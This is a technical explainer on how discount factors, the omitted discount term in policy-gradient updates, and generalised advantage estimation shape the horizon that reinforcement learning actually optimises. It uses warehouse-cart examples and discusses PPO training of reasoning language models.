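# Discount factors and the horizon that reinforcement learning actually optimises

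## What a discount factor is meant to do, and three meanings of horizon

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward on later attempts. Actions can have consequences much later, so the algorithm needs a way to weigh early rewards against late ones. It usually uses a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. γ often doesn't match how far ahead the trained program looks, although practitioners tend to read it that way. Understanding why requires separating the formula in which γ appears, the training that uses it, and the behaviour that results.

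### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a cart carries parcels around a warehouse. Its control program is the *agent*. At each time step the agent receives a *state*, which describes the situation (position, load, wear on the wheels), and picks an *action*, such as moving one square north. It then receives a new state and a *reward*, a single number that in this example is 1 for a delivered parcel, −20 for a broken wheel and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. In most current systems a neural network computes a probability for each action, and training changes the network's parameters. An *episode* is one run from start to end, such as a working shift. Tasks without a natural end are called continuing tasks. The standard mathematical model of this setup is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

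The *return* from a given step is the total reward from that step onward, with later rewards discounted. A *value function* V(s) gives the expected return from state s under a given policy. Nobody knows this function in advance for a real warehouse, so many algorithms learn an estimate of it alongside the policy. When an algorithm uses this estimate to train the policy, the estimate is called a *critic*.

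*Temporal-difference learning* is the common way to train a critic. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the algorithm applies the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where η is a small step size. Suppose the critic predicts 3.0 for the cart's present square and 3.4 for the next one, the move earns nothing, γ is 0.99 and η is 0.1. The target is 0.99 × 3.4 = 3.366, and the estimate for the present square rises from 3.0 to about 3.037. Training one estimate on another like this goes by the name of bootstrapping.

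*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. The algorithm makes an action more probable in a given state if the rewards that followed it were better than the critic predicted, and less probable if they were worse. The gradient is the slope of the expected return with respect to the network's parameters. *Stochastic gradient descent* is a general procedure for following a slope that can only be estimated. It estimates the slope from a sample (a few hundred recorded shifts, rather than every shift that could happen), takes a small step, and repeats. Machine learning usually steps downhill to reduce an error, but here the steps go uphill to increase the return. Any single estimate is noisy and at best right on average. Kevin Murphy warns in his overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that policy-gradient estimates can have very high variance and so converge slowly, which is one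 reason to compare the rewards with a critic's predictions.

### The discounted return and the nominal horizon

With r for the reward at each step, the return from step t is

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + γ³ r(t+3) + …

Murphy describes two purposes for γ in this formula. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction could go on forever, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also encourages the agent to reach rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

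The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the nominal horizon, the number people usually quote for a discount factor. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, because the weight declines gradually, halving every 69 steps. A reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate reward, and one 1,000 steps away has about 0.004%.

| γ | Nominal horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 1,000 steps |
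|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

These horizons are measured in steps, not seconds. In Murphy's illustration, γ = 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second corresponds to a horizon of two seconds. If a designer makes the cart decide ten times as often and leaves γ unchanged, its nominal horizon becomes ten times shorter in clock time.

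Suppose a strip of rough floor offers the cart a shortcut. Taking it earns one extra parcel almost at once, worth 1, but damages a wheel that breaks 600 steps later, for a reward of −20. With γ = 0.99, the breakdown subtracts only about 0.05 from the return, so taking the shortcut is better. With γ = 0.999, it subtracts about 11, so avoiding the shortcut is better. The size of the penalty matters as well as its delay. Even at γ = 0.99, where 600 steps is six nominal horizons, a breakdown penalty of more than about 416 would outweigh the parcel.

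One reason to count a late reward for less is the risk that it never arrives. If every step carried a 1% chance of ending the shift, a reward t steps away would arrive with probability 0.99ᵗ, and a cart that valued all parcels equally should discount at exactly γ = 0.99. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, point out that this is a strong assumption, because the risk must be both constant and known. If the agent is unsure how high the risk is, the right discount function is generally not exponential. One natural assumption about the uncertainty gives 1/(1+kt), where k is a constant. This function falls more slowly at long delays than exponential discounting does, and it fits measured human and animal choices better.

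Often nobody has such a risk in mind. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, distinguish applications where γ near 1 reflects what the designer wants from those where γ is an artificial parameter that keeps gradient estimates from varying too much or makes the algorithm converge. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, complains that implementers typically give no reason for the value they use. He also distinguishes the training discount, which the learning algorithm uses, from the evaluation discount, which somebody uses to judge the finished policy. Using γ for both tends to obscure the difference. The evaluation discount is often 1, as when the warehouse's owner counts parcels over the whole shift and values one at four o'clock as much as one at nine.

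### From the formula to the trained policy

The policy network does not take γ as an input. γ affects the network only through training, where the algorithm multiplies by γ when it adds up rewards or forms a temporal-difference target, and the results determine the size and sign of each parameter update. Two training runs that ended with identical parameters would make the cart behave identically, whatever γ each had used, unless the designer had added a planning routine that applies a discount while the cart is running.

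So there are three separate questions about the cart and its rough floor, even when γ is 0.999 and the formula gives a loss of 11 against a gain of 1.

Ideally, the expected update, which is the average over every possible shift, points in a direction that increases the discounted return. It may not do this in real code, which may split shifts into fragments, discount later rewards a second time, or use the critic's predictions in place of rewards.

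Finite, noisy training may learn only part of the objective. Even when updates are right on average, the agent may learn nothing about the wheel, because too few of the recorded shifts contain a breakdown or because ordinary variation over hundreds of steps of deliveries hides the effect.

Horizon can mean how far ahead the finished policy acts. If the designer also deducts 2 points for every jolt, the cart learns to keep off the strip. An onlooker might credit it with 600 steps of foresight, but the jolt penalty alone would have produced the same behaviour. A fair test would change the delayed consequence in a way the cart can detect, keep everything near-term fixed, and see whether its choice changes.

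The word "horizon" is used for three quantities that need not be equal. The nominal horizon is calculated from the discount factor γ as 1/(1−γ). The training horizon is how long after an action its consequences still measurably change the policy updates. The behavioural horizon is how far ahead the trained policy's choices respond to consequences.

### A fork where patience reverses itself

An observer could not infer γ from an agent's behaviour even if the agent optimised perfectly. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a choice between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in successive steps, so its discounted return is 50γ − 50γ².

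That expression is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5, and falls back to 4.5 at γ = 0.9. It equals 10 at γ = (1 ± √0.2)/2, or about 0.28 and 0.72, and the right branch is better only between those values. When γ is very small, the 50 hardly counts. In the middle range, the 50 counts and the −50 one step later counts much less. Near 1, the two almost cancel, so the 10 is the better choice again.

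Raising γ can switch an agent's preference more than once. In the first fork, an optimal agent goes right only when γ is between 0.28 and 0.72, so agents with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 both go left. Someone who sees an optimal agent go left can therefore rule out that range, but can't tell whether its γ is below or above it. In other problems the preference switches only once. A second fork from Samiei and colleagues offers 10 now or a jackpot of 200 four steps later, and the agent switches from the immediate reward to the jackpot at about γ = 0.47.

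Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that there is no limit to the number of reversals. For any even number of chosen points between 0 and 1, there is a problem with two policies in which the better policy switches at every point. Their construction compares a fixed reward of 1 with a chain of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …. The chain's value is a polynomial in γ, and one can set the coefficients so that it crosses 1 at the chosen points.

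### Where the switching stops

In a finite problem, one with finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy stops switching at some γ below 1. For any fixed policy, the value of a state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it crosses zero only finitely often unless it is zero everywhere. Only finitely many policies assign one action to each state, so there is a last crossing, and a policy that is optimal beyond it stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

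A policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 is called Blackwell-optimal, after the statistician David Blackwell. The *Blackwell discount factor* is the threshold above which the optimal policies at every γ are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. For the fork it is about 0.72, and the Blackwell-optimal choice is the left branch. Grand-Clément and Petrik, who introduced the threshold, note that earlier work often confused it with a weaker one, above which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In one of their examples, a policy is optimal from γ = 0.5 upward, but another policy is equally good at exactly γ = 0.75. An algorithm run at 0.75 might return that second policy, which is not Blackwell-optimal, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75 rather than 0.5.

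Knowing that the threshold exists is of limited help in choosing γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a general upper bound on it from the number of states and the size of the rewards. For the fork, which needs four states, the bound is about 1 − 10⁻⁴⁰.

Denis gives a case with a simple threshold. An agent can stay put and collect a tiny reward ε at every step, or walk H steps down a corridor that pays nothing and then collect 1 at every step forever. Staying is better when ε > γ^H. With ε = 0.01 and H = 1,000, the threshold is γ ≈ 0.9954, which gives a nominal horizon of about 218 steps. At γ = 0.99 the agent stays put, but above the threshold it walks the corridor. A large enough reward can therefore determine the agent's choice even when it lies well beyond the nominal horizon.

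Denis proposes to call any γ below the Blackwell threshold myopic, along with any policy learned with it, and adds that the optimal policy for a myopic γ must do worse than a Blackwell-optimal one. That last claim is false in the fork, where γ = 0.1 is far below the threshold and still selects the left branch. It is safer to call a discounted objective myopic and leave open whether the resulting policy is. A training discount above the threshold is also not always best, since a lower one can yield a better policy when data is limited, as Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*.

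### A warning about "effective horizon"

The phrase "effective horizon" is common in the literature but has no settled meaning. Samiei and colleagues use it for 1/(1−γ). *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does the same for continuing tasks, but for episodic tasks it uses the phrase for the maximum expected time to reach the end of the episode. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the phrase means the number of steps that hold all but a fraction ε of the total discount weight. At γ = 0.99, that is 69 steps for ε = 0.5 and 459 for ε = 0.01.

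Lefebvre and Durand replace γ in the formula 1/(1−γ) with the Blackwell discount factor. The effective horizon then depends only on the problem, and for the fork it is about 3.6 steps. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses "effective horizon" to mean roughly the number of steps of exhaustive search needed to find the best next action. It works with γ = 1, where 1/(1−γ) is infinite.

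## The discount term that policy-gradient code leaves out

The exact gradient of the discounted return contains γ in two places, but most policy-gradient code keeps only one of them. Such code would not follow the exact gradient even with a perfect critic and unlimited data.

### Deriving the exact gradient

Let J be the expected discounted return of a whole episode:

J = E[ r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … ]

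Here E is the average over all episodes the policy could produce. An episode's probability is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. Only the policy's probabilities depend on the network's parameters.

The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per action. Write u(t) for the slope of the log-probability of the action at step t. It is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable. The gradient is then

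∇J = E[ Σ u(t) × (r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …) ]

with the sum running over the steps t. An action can't change the rewards that came before it, and their products with u(t) average to zero. That leaves γᵗr(t) + γᵗ⁺¹r(t+1) + …, which is γᵗ times the return G(t). So

∇J = E[ Σ γᵗ G(t) u(t) ]

Subtracting the critic's prediction from G(t) leaves this average unchanged.

The γ inside G(t) discounts rewards for their delay after the action, while the factor γᵗ discounts for the delay between the start of the episode and the action.

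Common code keeps the discount inside G(t), where the critic also uses it, and drops the other:

practical update = E[ Σ G(t) u(t) ]

With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the weight in the exact gradient falls to about 0.007 by step 500, while the practical update gives every step a weight of 1. The second half of the episode therefore has about 0.7% of the total weight in the exact gradient and 50% in the practical update.

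Leaving out γᵗ strengthens later updates but does not make the agent more far-sighted. Suppose the cart reaches the strip of rough floor at step 300, and taking the shortcut would break a wheel at step 900. The breakdown is again 600 steps away, so the shortcut is worth about 0.95 when discounted to step 300. The exact update multiplies this by 0.99³⁰⁰, about 0.05, and the practical update multiplies it by 1. Both push the cart towards the shortcut. The push is about 20 times stronger without γᵗ, but the weight of the breakdown relative to the parcel is unchanged.

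Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library. All eight omit the discount term from the policy update, and only one of the original papers points this out. Two of the papers make false claims about the gradient. One of them, the 2016 A3C paper, describes the practical update as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected return.

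### Why programmers drop it

With the discount term included, the policy would learn little from late states. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland et al., 2021) gives the usual argument for leaving it out. On many simulated-robot tasks, people train with γ = 0.99, a nominal horizon of 100 steps, but evaluate the robot by its total reward over 1,000 steps. The exact gradient would optimise an objective that gives little weight to the last 900 of those steps, which few people want.

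Raising γ to 0.999 or 1 everywhere would be the consistent remedy, but performance generally got worse when Tang and colleagues tried 0.999 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Practitioners therefore keep a low γ in the critic, where it makes learning easier, and weight all steps equally in the policy update.

Another reason to leave the factor out is that including it wastes data. Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, was early in pointing out the missing factor and derived corrected algorithms that include it. He then advised against using them unless maximising the discounted return is absolutely critical, because their updates fade to nothing after the first part of each episode. If early and late states have nothing in common, the discounted objective requires the algorithm to neglect the late ones. But a cart meets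 much the same aisles and shelves all day, so it could learn from step 800 how to behave at step 8.

### Looking for the objective that remains

Thomas suggested that the practical update maximises something close to the average reward per step. He illustrated this with a task in which the state rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 whatever the agent does, and the reward falls with the squared distance between the agent's action and the state. The policy's only parameter is its average action, which is the same in every state. With γ = 1, the best value is about 0.5. Lower γ gives the early states more weight, so the best value falls to about 0.45 at γ = 0.995 and 0.01 at γ = 0.5. The corrected algorithms found these lower values, but the usual ones settled near 0.5 every time.

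He also proved a version of this for natural gradients in continuing tasks. Natural gradients measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's action probabilities rather than its parameters. The practical update points in the same direction as the natural gradient of average reward under a condition that holds, for example, when the policy doesn't affect how often each state comes up. That is true in his illustration but rarely where horizons matter, because delayed consequences normally arise through changed states. A cart that takes the rough floor, for instance, spends more of its time with a worn wheel.

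Nota and Thomas proved that in episodic tasks, the update without the discount term may not be the gradient of any objective. In their example, the agent makes at most two decisions. It first continues with probability p or stops and gets nothing. If it continues, it collects a reward of 1 with probability q or declines it. Separate parameters control p and q.

The expected discounted return is γpq. Writing p′ and q′ for the slopes of p and q in their own parameters, the two updates are:

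| | Update to the first parameter | Update to the second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | γp′q | γpq′ |
| Practical update | γp′q | pq′ |

The second decision comes one step into the episode, so the practical update leaves out a factor of γ there. Without that factor, the update is not the gradient of any smooth objective. If it were, the rate at which its first component changes with the second parameter would equal the rate at which its second component changes with the first. These rates are γp′q′ and p′q′, which differ whenever γ is below 1.

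If the practical update were the gradient of some function, its sum along any path that returns to its starting point would be zero, just as a walk that ends where it began has no net climb. Suppose γ = 0.9 and both probabilities start at 0.1. The path raises p to 0.9, raises q to 0.9, lowers p back to 0.1 and then lowers q back to 0.1. The practical update sums to 0.064 along this path, so it is not the gradient of any function.

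An update that is not a gradient can still work, as this one does in this task. For any γ above 0, both entries in the practical update are positive, so the agent still learns to continue and collect.

Another example from Nota and Thomas does end with a bad policy. It has γ = 0 and a policy with one parameter, which sets the probability of choosing action A over action B in every state. In the starting state, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −1. In the next state, A gives −2 and leads to a reward of 100 one step later, while B gives 2 and leads to −100. Always choosing A is best, because it gives both the higher immediate reward at the start and the higher total, 99 against −99.

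The exact gradient at γ = 0 counts only the starting state and favours A. The practical update counts both states equally but still uses only immediate rewards. A's immediate reward is 2 higher in the starting state, but B's is 4 higher in the next one, so the probability of B rises towards 1 and the policy approaches the worst possible result by both the discounted and the undiscounted measure.

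The shared parameter causes the failure. If the policy could choose separately in each state, the late decision couldn't spoil the early one. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, mention a proof by Laroche and Tachet that the practical update can reach the optimal policy for the discounted objective when the policy is a table with separate entries for each state and the algorithm knows the true values. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which share parameters between all states. Nota and Thomas say that similar failures are possible at γ = 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough, though they don't show how often real tasks have this structure.

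Their theorem is also narrower than its reputation suggests. The paper's October 2026 revision limits it to the average update in episodic tasks, with exact values and data from the current policy. It doesn't cover natural gradients, training on stored data from older policies, or updates that include a bonus for random behaviour. PPO builds a temporary objective for each batch of data, and that objective does have a gradient, but the theorem concerns the update as the policy and its data change.

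### Half of the undiscounted gradient

Tang and colleagues offer a more sympathetic reading. The undiscounted return of an episode can be rewritten using discounted values:

undiscounted return = E[ V(s₀) + (1−γ) × (V(s₁) + V(s₂) + …) ]

where each V uses the lower γ. To check the formula, take a reward of 1 that arrives k steps after the start. It contributes γᵏ through the value of the first state. Its contributions through the later states add up to 1 − γᵏ, and the total is 1.

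The policy affects this expression through the discounted value of each state and through how often the agent visits each state. The full gradient has a term for each effect. Tang and colleagues show that the practical update is exactly the value term, with the visit frequencies held fixed, and call it a partial gradient of the undiscounted return. The missing term is hard to estimate because it requires knowing how an action changes which states the agent visits over the rest of the episode.

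The missing term can contain nearly all of a decision's effect. If the cart takes the shortcut at the start of its shift and the wheel breaks 600 steps later, the undiscounted loss is 20. At γ = 0.99, about 0.05 of that loss appears in the value of the first state. The other 19.95 appears in the values of later states, in which the wheel is already close to breaking. The cart is in those states because it took the shortcut, but the practical update leaves out that connection. It trains decisions throughout the shift but evaluates each one with a nominal horizon of 100 steps.

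The partial-gradient result assumes that an episode ends because of the state it reaches. Many robot tasks instead end at a fixed time limit, and the result does not hold for them unless the state includes the time.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) shows that the missing term is at most a constant times 1−γ. The practical update therefore converges to a point where the undiscounted gradient is zero if the algorithm shrinks its step size at a suitable rate and raises γ towards 1 quickly enough to match. In favourable cases, this point is a locally optimal policy.

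This justifies the practical update when γ is very close to 1, but it guarantees little at a fixed 0.99. The constant can be very large because it grows with the number of states, the largest possible return and the sensitivity of the state visits to the parameters. Nota also assumes a smoothness property that, as he acknowledges, standard neural networks rarely have.

### Experiments on simulated robots

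Zhang and colleagues measured the mismatch's practical effect by training PPO on robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with at most 1,000 steps per episode and 30 runs per setting. They included the time step in the state and switched off generalised advantage estimation because its parameter λ acts much like another discount.

They began with the case where the goal is the undiscounted return. Giving every step equal weight in the policy update is then correct, and the discount in the critic introduces the error. They tried discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1 in the critic. The best value was below 1 in every task, and 1 usually hurt performance.

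Noise explains part of this. A critic with γ = 1 has to learn from the sum of up to 1,000 variable rewards, and a lower γ shrinks the later ones. So Zhang and colleagues switched to bootstrapping from the next state, where γ scales the noise of only one step. This improved the results at γ = 1 in four tasks, but values below 1 were still better.

They then reduced the noise again by giving the critic extra sampled transitions from each state and averaging over them. At γ = 0.99 the extra samples mostly did not hurt performance, but at γ = 1 performance dropped significantly in four of six tasks. Less noise should not make an accurate critic worse, but the extra samples rely on the critic's predictions for states it had not trained on, so the drop suggests that a critic with γ = 1 generalises poorly.

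Another test replaced discounting with a cut-off. The critic predicted the plain sum of rewards over the next H steps, so changing H changed the horizon without scaling down the noise. No episode lasted longer than 1,000 steps, so H = 1,024 covered every episode in full, yet the best H was usually smaller. When the network had to learn all the horizons from 1 to 1,024 together, whichever one the policy used, short horizons lost their advantage and 1,024 was almost always among the best.

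Zhang and colleagues conclude that a short horizon helps partly because the network can more easily learn the internal features it needs for the prediction. They describe the critic's γ as a trade-off between bias, variance and representation. They don't claim that representation always gets harder as γ rises, and their evidence about representation is indirect, because they infer the quality of the features from the robots' scores. A small calculation supports their explanation. In a chain of 100 states described by 30 random features, the lowest achievable prediction error grew with γ even without noise.

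In their other case, the discounted return is the true objective, so the theoretically correct update includes the factor γᵗ. They restored it in a version called DisPPO and compared that with ordinary PPO on 12 tasks, each pairing a discount factor with one of two simulated robots, Ant or HalfCheetah. Ordinary PPO did better on 8 of the 12, even when measured by discounted return.

To find out why, they built a version with two policies on one shared network. The policy that controlled the robot used the weight γᵗ. The other policy used the remaining weight, 1−γᵗ, and could affect the robot only through the shared features. This version beat DisPPO in all 8 of those tasks and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5 of them by the end of training. Late steps seem to help mainly by teaching the network useful features.

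Late steps can also push the policy in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues changed the tasks so that the reward switched sign once γᵗ fell below 0.05, which happens at step 59 when γ = 0.95. What the robot does after that has almost no effect on the discounted return, but ordinary PPO gave those steps full weight and learned from their reversed rewards. DisPPO and the two-policy version beat it by a large margin in 10 of the 12 tasks. Few real tasks reverse their rewards partway through, so the experiment shows that leaving out the discount term can do serious harm, but not that it commonly does.

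### Whether restoring the factor helps

If the goal is to maximise the undiscounted return, restoring γᵗ in full is counterproductive because it gives less weight to later states, which matter as much as early ones. A mild version may still help. Tang and colleagues kept γ = 0.99 in the value estimates but weighted the policy updates by roughly 0.999ᵗ, which falls only to about 0.37 by step 1,000. This generally beat ordinary PPO on total reward over 1,000 steps. They suspect it helps because evaluation stops at step 1,000, so decisions just before then can affect little of the total reward.

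If the goal is to maximise the discounted return, the plain factor is correct on average but makes little use of data from later steps. Che, Vasan and Mahmood (2023), in *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods*, propose averaging the factor over all visits to a state. Suppose the cart passes the loading bay at steps 0, 200, 400, 600 and 800. With γ = 0.99, the plain factor gives those visits weights of 1, 0.13, 0.02, 0.002 and 0.0003, so most of what the cart learns there comes from the first visit. Averaging gives each visit a weight of about 0.23, which keeps the bay's total influence the same and makes the estimate less noisy. In large tasks, where exact repeat visits are rare, a regression model estimates the average.

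Other researchers avoid weighting the states at all. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) describes a method by Tosatto and colleagues that uses a form of temporal-difference learning to learn the gradient of the value function directly.

Che and colleagues report that their correction finds the optimal policy in a two-state problem where the usual update fails. On standard robot benchmarks, it outperforms the uncorrected algorithms in tasks where the missing factor causes a large bias and performs about the same in the others.

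## How advantage estimates and cut-offs weaken distant rewards

Most policy-gradient code applies a second decay on top of γ through generalised advantage estimation, the usual method for deciding how strongly to reinforce each action. A parameter called λ (lambda) controls the strength of this decay. At common settings, λ reduces the direct effect of a late reward far more than γ does. An accurate critic can compensate, so the same λ may be harmless in one training run and remove the influence of distant rewards almost entirely in another.

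### Building the estimate

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. The algorithm can't observe this directly, so it has to estimate it from the rewards that followed the action, which are right on average but noisy, and the critic's predictions, which are steadier but may be wrong. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) sets out a way to combine the two.

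Write V(t) for the critic's prediction at step t. The building block is the prediction error from the temporal-difference rule

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

In the earlier example, the critic's prediction rises from 3.0 to 3.4 and γ is 0.99, so the error is 0.366 and the move appears to be better than average by that amount. This estimate uses one observed reward and relies on the critic for the rest of the shift.

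An estimate that waits one more step uses two observed rewards:

r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² V(t+2) − V(t) = δ(t) + γ δ(t+1)

V(t+1) appears in both errors with opposite signs, so it cancels. In the same way, an estimate that uses k observed rewards equals the sum of k errors weighted by 1, γ, γ² and so on.

Generalised advantage estimation averages the estimates of every length. The k-step estimate gets the weight (1−λ)λᵏ⁻¹, so at λ = 0.95 the one-step estimate has 5% of the total weight, the two-step estimate 4.75%, and so on. The error l steps ahead appears in every estimate longer than l steps. Those estimates have a combined weight of λˡ, and the error already has a factor of γˡ, so the average is

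advantage estimate = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

At λ = 0, only δ(t) remains. At λ = 1, every prediction except V(t) cancels, which leaves the observed discounted return minus V(t).

The time constant of the decay is 1/(1−γλ), which is the formula for the nominal horizon with γλ in place of γ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the time constant is about 17 steps, compared with a nominal horizon of 100.

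| γ | λ | Time constant (steps) | Weight of an error 100 steps ahead | Weight of an error 1,000 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 17 | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.005 | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the nominal horizon ten times longer, but if λ stays at 0.95, the time constant grows only from 17 to 20 steps, and it is still 20 when γ = 1.

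At γ = 0.999, the wheel breakdown 600 steps after the cart's shortcut should subtract about 11 from the shortcut's value. But if λ is 0.95 and the critic's predictions don't account for the wheel, the breakdown subtracts only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ from the advantage estimate. The extra parcel adds 1, so the algorithm reinforces the shortcut.

### When an accurate critic makes up for the decay

An exact critic predicts the average discounted return correctly in every state. Once the cart has taken the shortcut, its state includes a damaged wheel, so the critic's prediction falls by about 11 at once. That fall is part of δ(t), which has a weight of 1. The later errors average zero because the critic's predictions already account for the average later rewards. Shrinking those errors with λ therefore changes the noise in the update but not its average.

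This works only if the state shows the damage. If the cart has no sensor for wheel wear, its state looks the same whether or not it took the shortcut, so no critic could predict the breakdown from that state alone.

Schulman and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of bias. They take the undiscounted return as the goal and treat γ as a way to reduce noise. A γ below 1 biases the update even when the critic is exact, because the critic then predicts discounted returns. A λ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is inaccurate. They found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ, probably because λ introduces far less bias than γ when the critic is reasonably accurate.

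They also describe λ as a discount on a modified reward. If one replaces each reward with the prediction error δ, the advantage estimate is the sum of these new rewards discounted by γλ. An exact critic moves the predictable consequences of an action into the new reward for that step, so the steeper discount doesn't shrink them. An inaccurate critic leaves some of those consequences in the new rewards many steps later, where the discount weakens them.

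An episode of ten actions shows the difference. It ends with a reward of 1 if the first action was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the other nine actions don't affect the reward. The policy starts out choosing the right first action half the time. Since γ is 1, the true advantage gap between the right and wrong first actions is 1.

An exact critic predicts 0.5 at the start, then 1 after the right action or 0 after the wrong one. Its first error is therefore +0.5 or −0.5 and all later errors are zero, so the gap is 1 for any λ. A critic that always predicts 0 produces no error until the reward arrives, nine steps after the first action, so at λ = 0.9 the gap is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

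A partly accurate critic gives a gap in between. Suppose it predicts 0.5 in the first five states and is exact from the sixth onward. Its prediction changes four steps after the first action, so the gap is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

| Critic | Gap at λ = 0 | Gap at λ = 0.9 | Gap at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact in every state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact from the sixth state onward | 0 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Always predicts 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 1 |

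How much λ weakens a distant reward's effect on an action's advantage estimate depends on the time until the critic's prediction changes, which may be much shorter than the time until the reward.

A gap of 0.39 still favours the right action, so the policy would eventually learn it if no other rewards were involved. But suppose the wrong action also gives an immediate reward of 0.5. The right action is still better by 0.5, but with the critic that always predicts 0, the estimated gap is 0.39 − 0.5, or about −0.11, so the update favours the wrong action. The update is myopic even though γ is 1 and the objective has no discount. Real critics change as they train, so an error like this may be temporary, but the policy trains on it in the meantime.

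### Language models and a single final reward

When developers train a language model to reason, each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Answers can run to thousands of tokens and typically get a single reward at the end, based on whether the final answer is correct. Developers usually set γ to 1, so the nominal horizon is infinite and any decay comes from λ.

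Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, write out the advantage estimate for this case. It is the sum of two parts:

- the later changes in the critic's prediction, each multiplied by λ once for every token of delay
- the final reward minus the critic's last prediction, multiplied by λ once for every token between the action and the end.

At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.006 for a token 100 places before the end and 5 × 10⁻²³ for one 1,000 places before it, so nearly all the credit for early tokens has to come from changes in the critic's predictions. Wang and colleagues checked an ordinary PPO critic against repeated completions of the same partial answers. The critic got the direction of these changes right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% later, which is close to chance.

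Some methods avoid the problem by not using a critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a token's distance from the end doesn't affect its credit. The drawback is that a decisive step in a proof gets no more credit than an irrelevant one in the same answer.

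### Why PPO's answers collapsed

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied PPO's usual settings to long mathematical reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The model's answers quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell.

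Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse mainly to how the critic was initialised. Developers often initialise it from a reward model, a network trained to score complete answers. It gives low scores to unfinished text, and the earlier the text breaks off, the lower the score. The critic's predictions therefore rise as an answer grows, for reasons unrelated to its quality, which produces a series of positive errors. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens received more inflated advantages. The checker did not favour short answers, so they attributed the shortening to this bias.

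Their remedy was to train the critic on answers from a fixed policy before letting the policy change. The collapse then disappeared.

λ has a part in this failure too. At λ = 1, the critic only supplies a baseline to subtract from the observed reward, and even a badly wrong baseline leaves the average update unchanged. At λ = 0.95, the critic's later predictions enter the estimate and can bias it. Yuan and colleagues don't report a run with λ = 1 and an untrained critic, which would have shown how much of the collapse depended on λ.

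Yuan and colleagues were also concerned about how the critic learns. PPO code normally uses the same λ to compute the critic's training targets and the policy's advantages. The final reward's direct contribution to the critic's target then shrinks by a factor of λ per token, so at λ = 0.95 almost none of it directly reaches the targets early in a long answer. They proposed using λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that the critic trains on the actual outcome at every token, and a lower λ for the policy.

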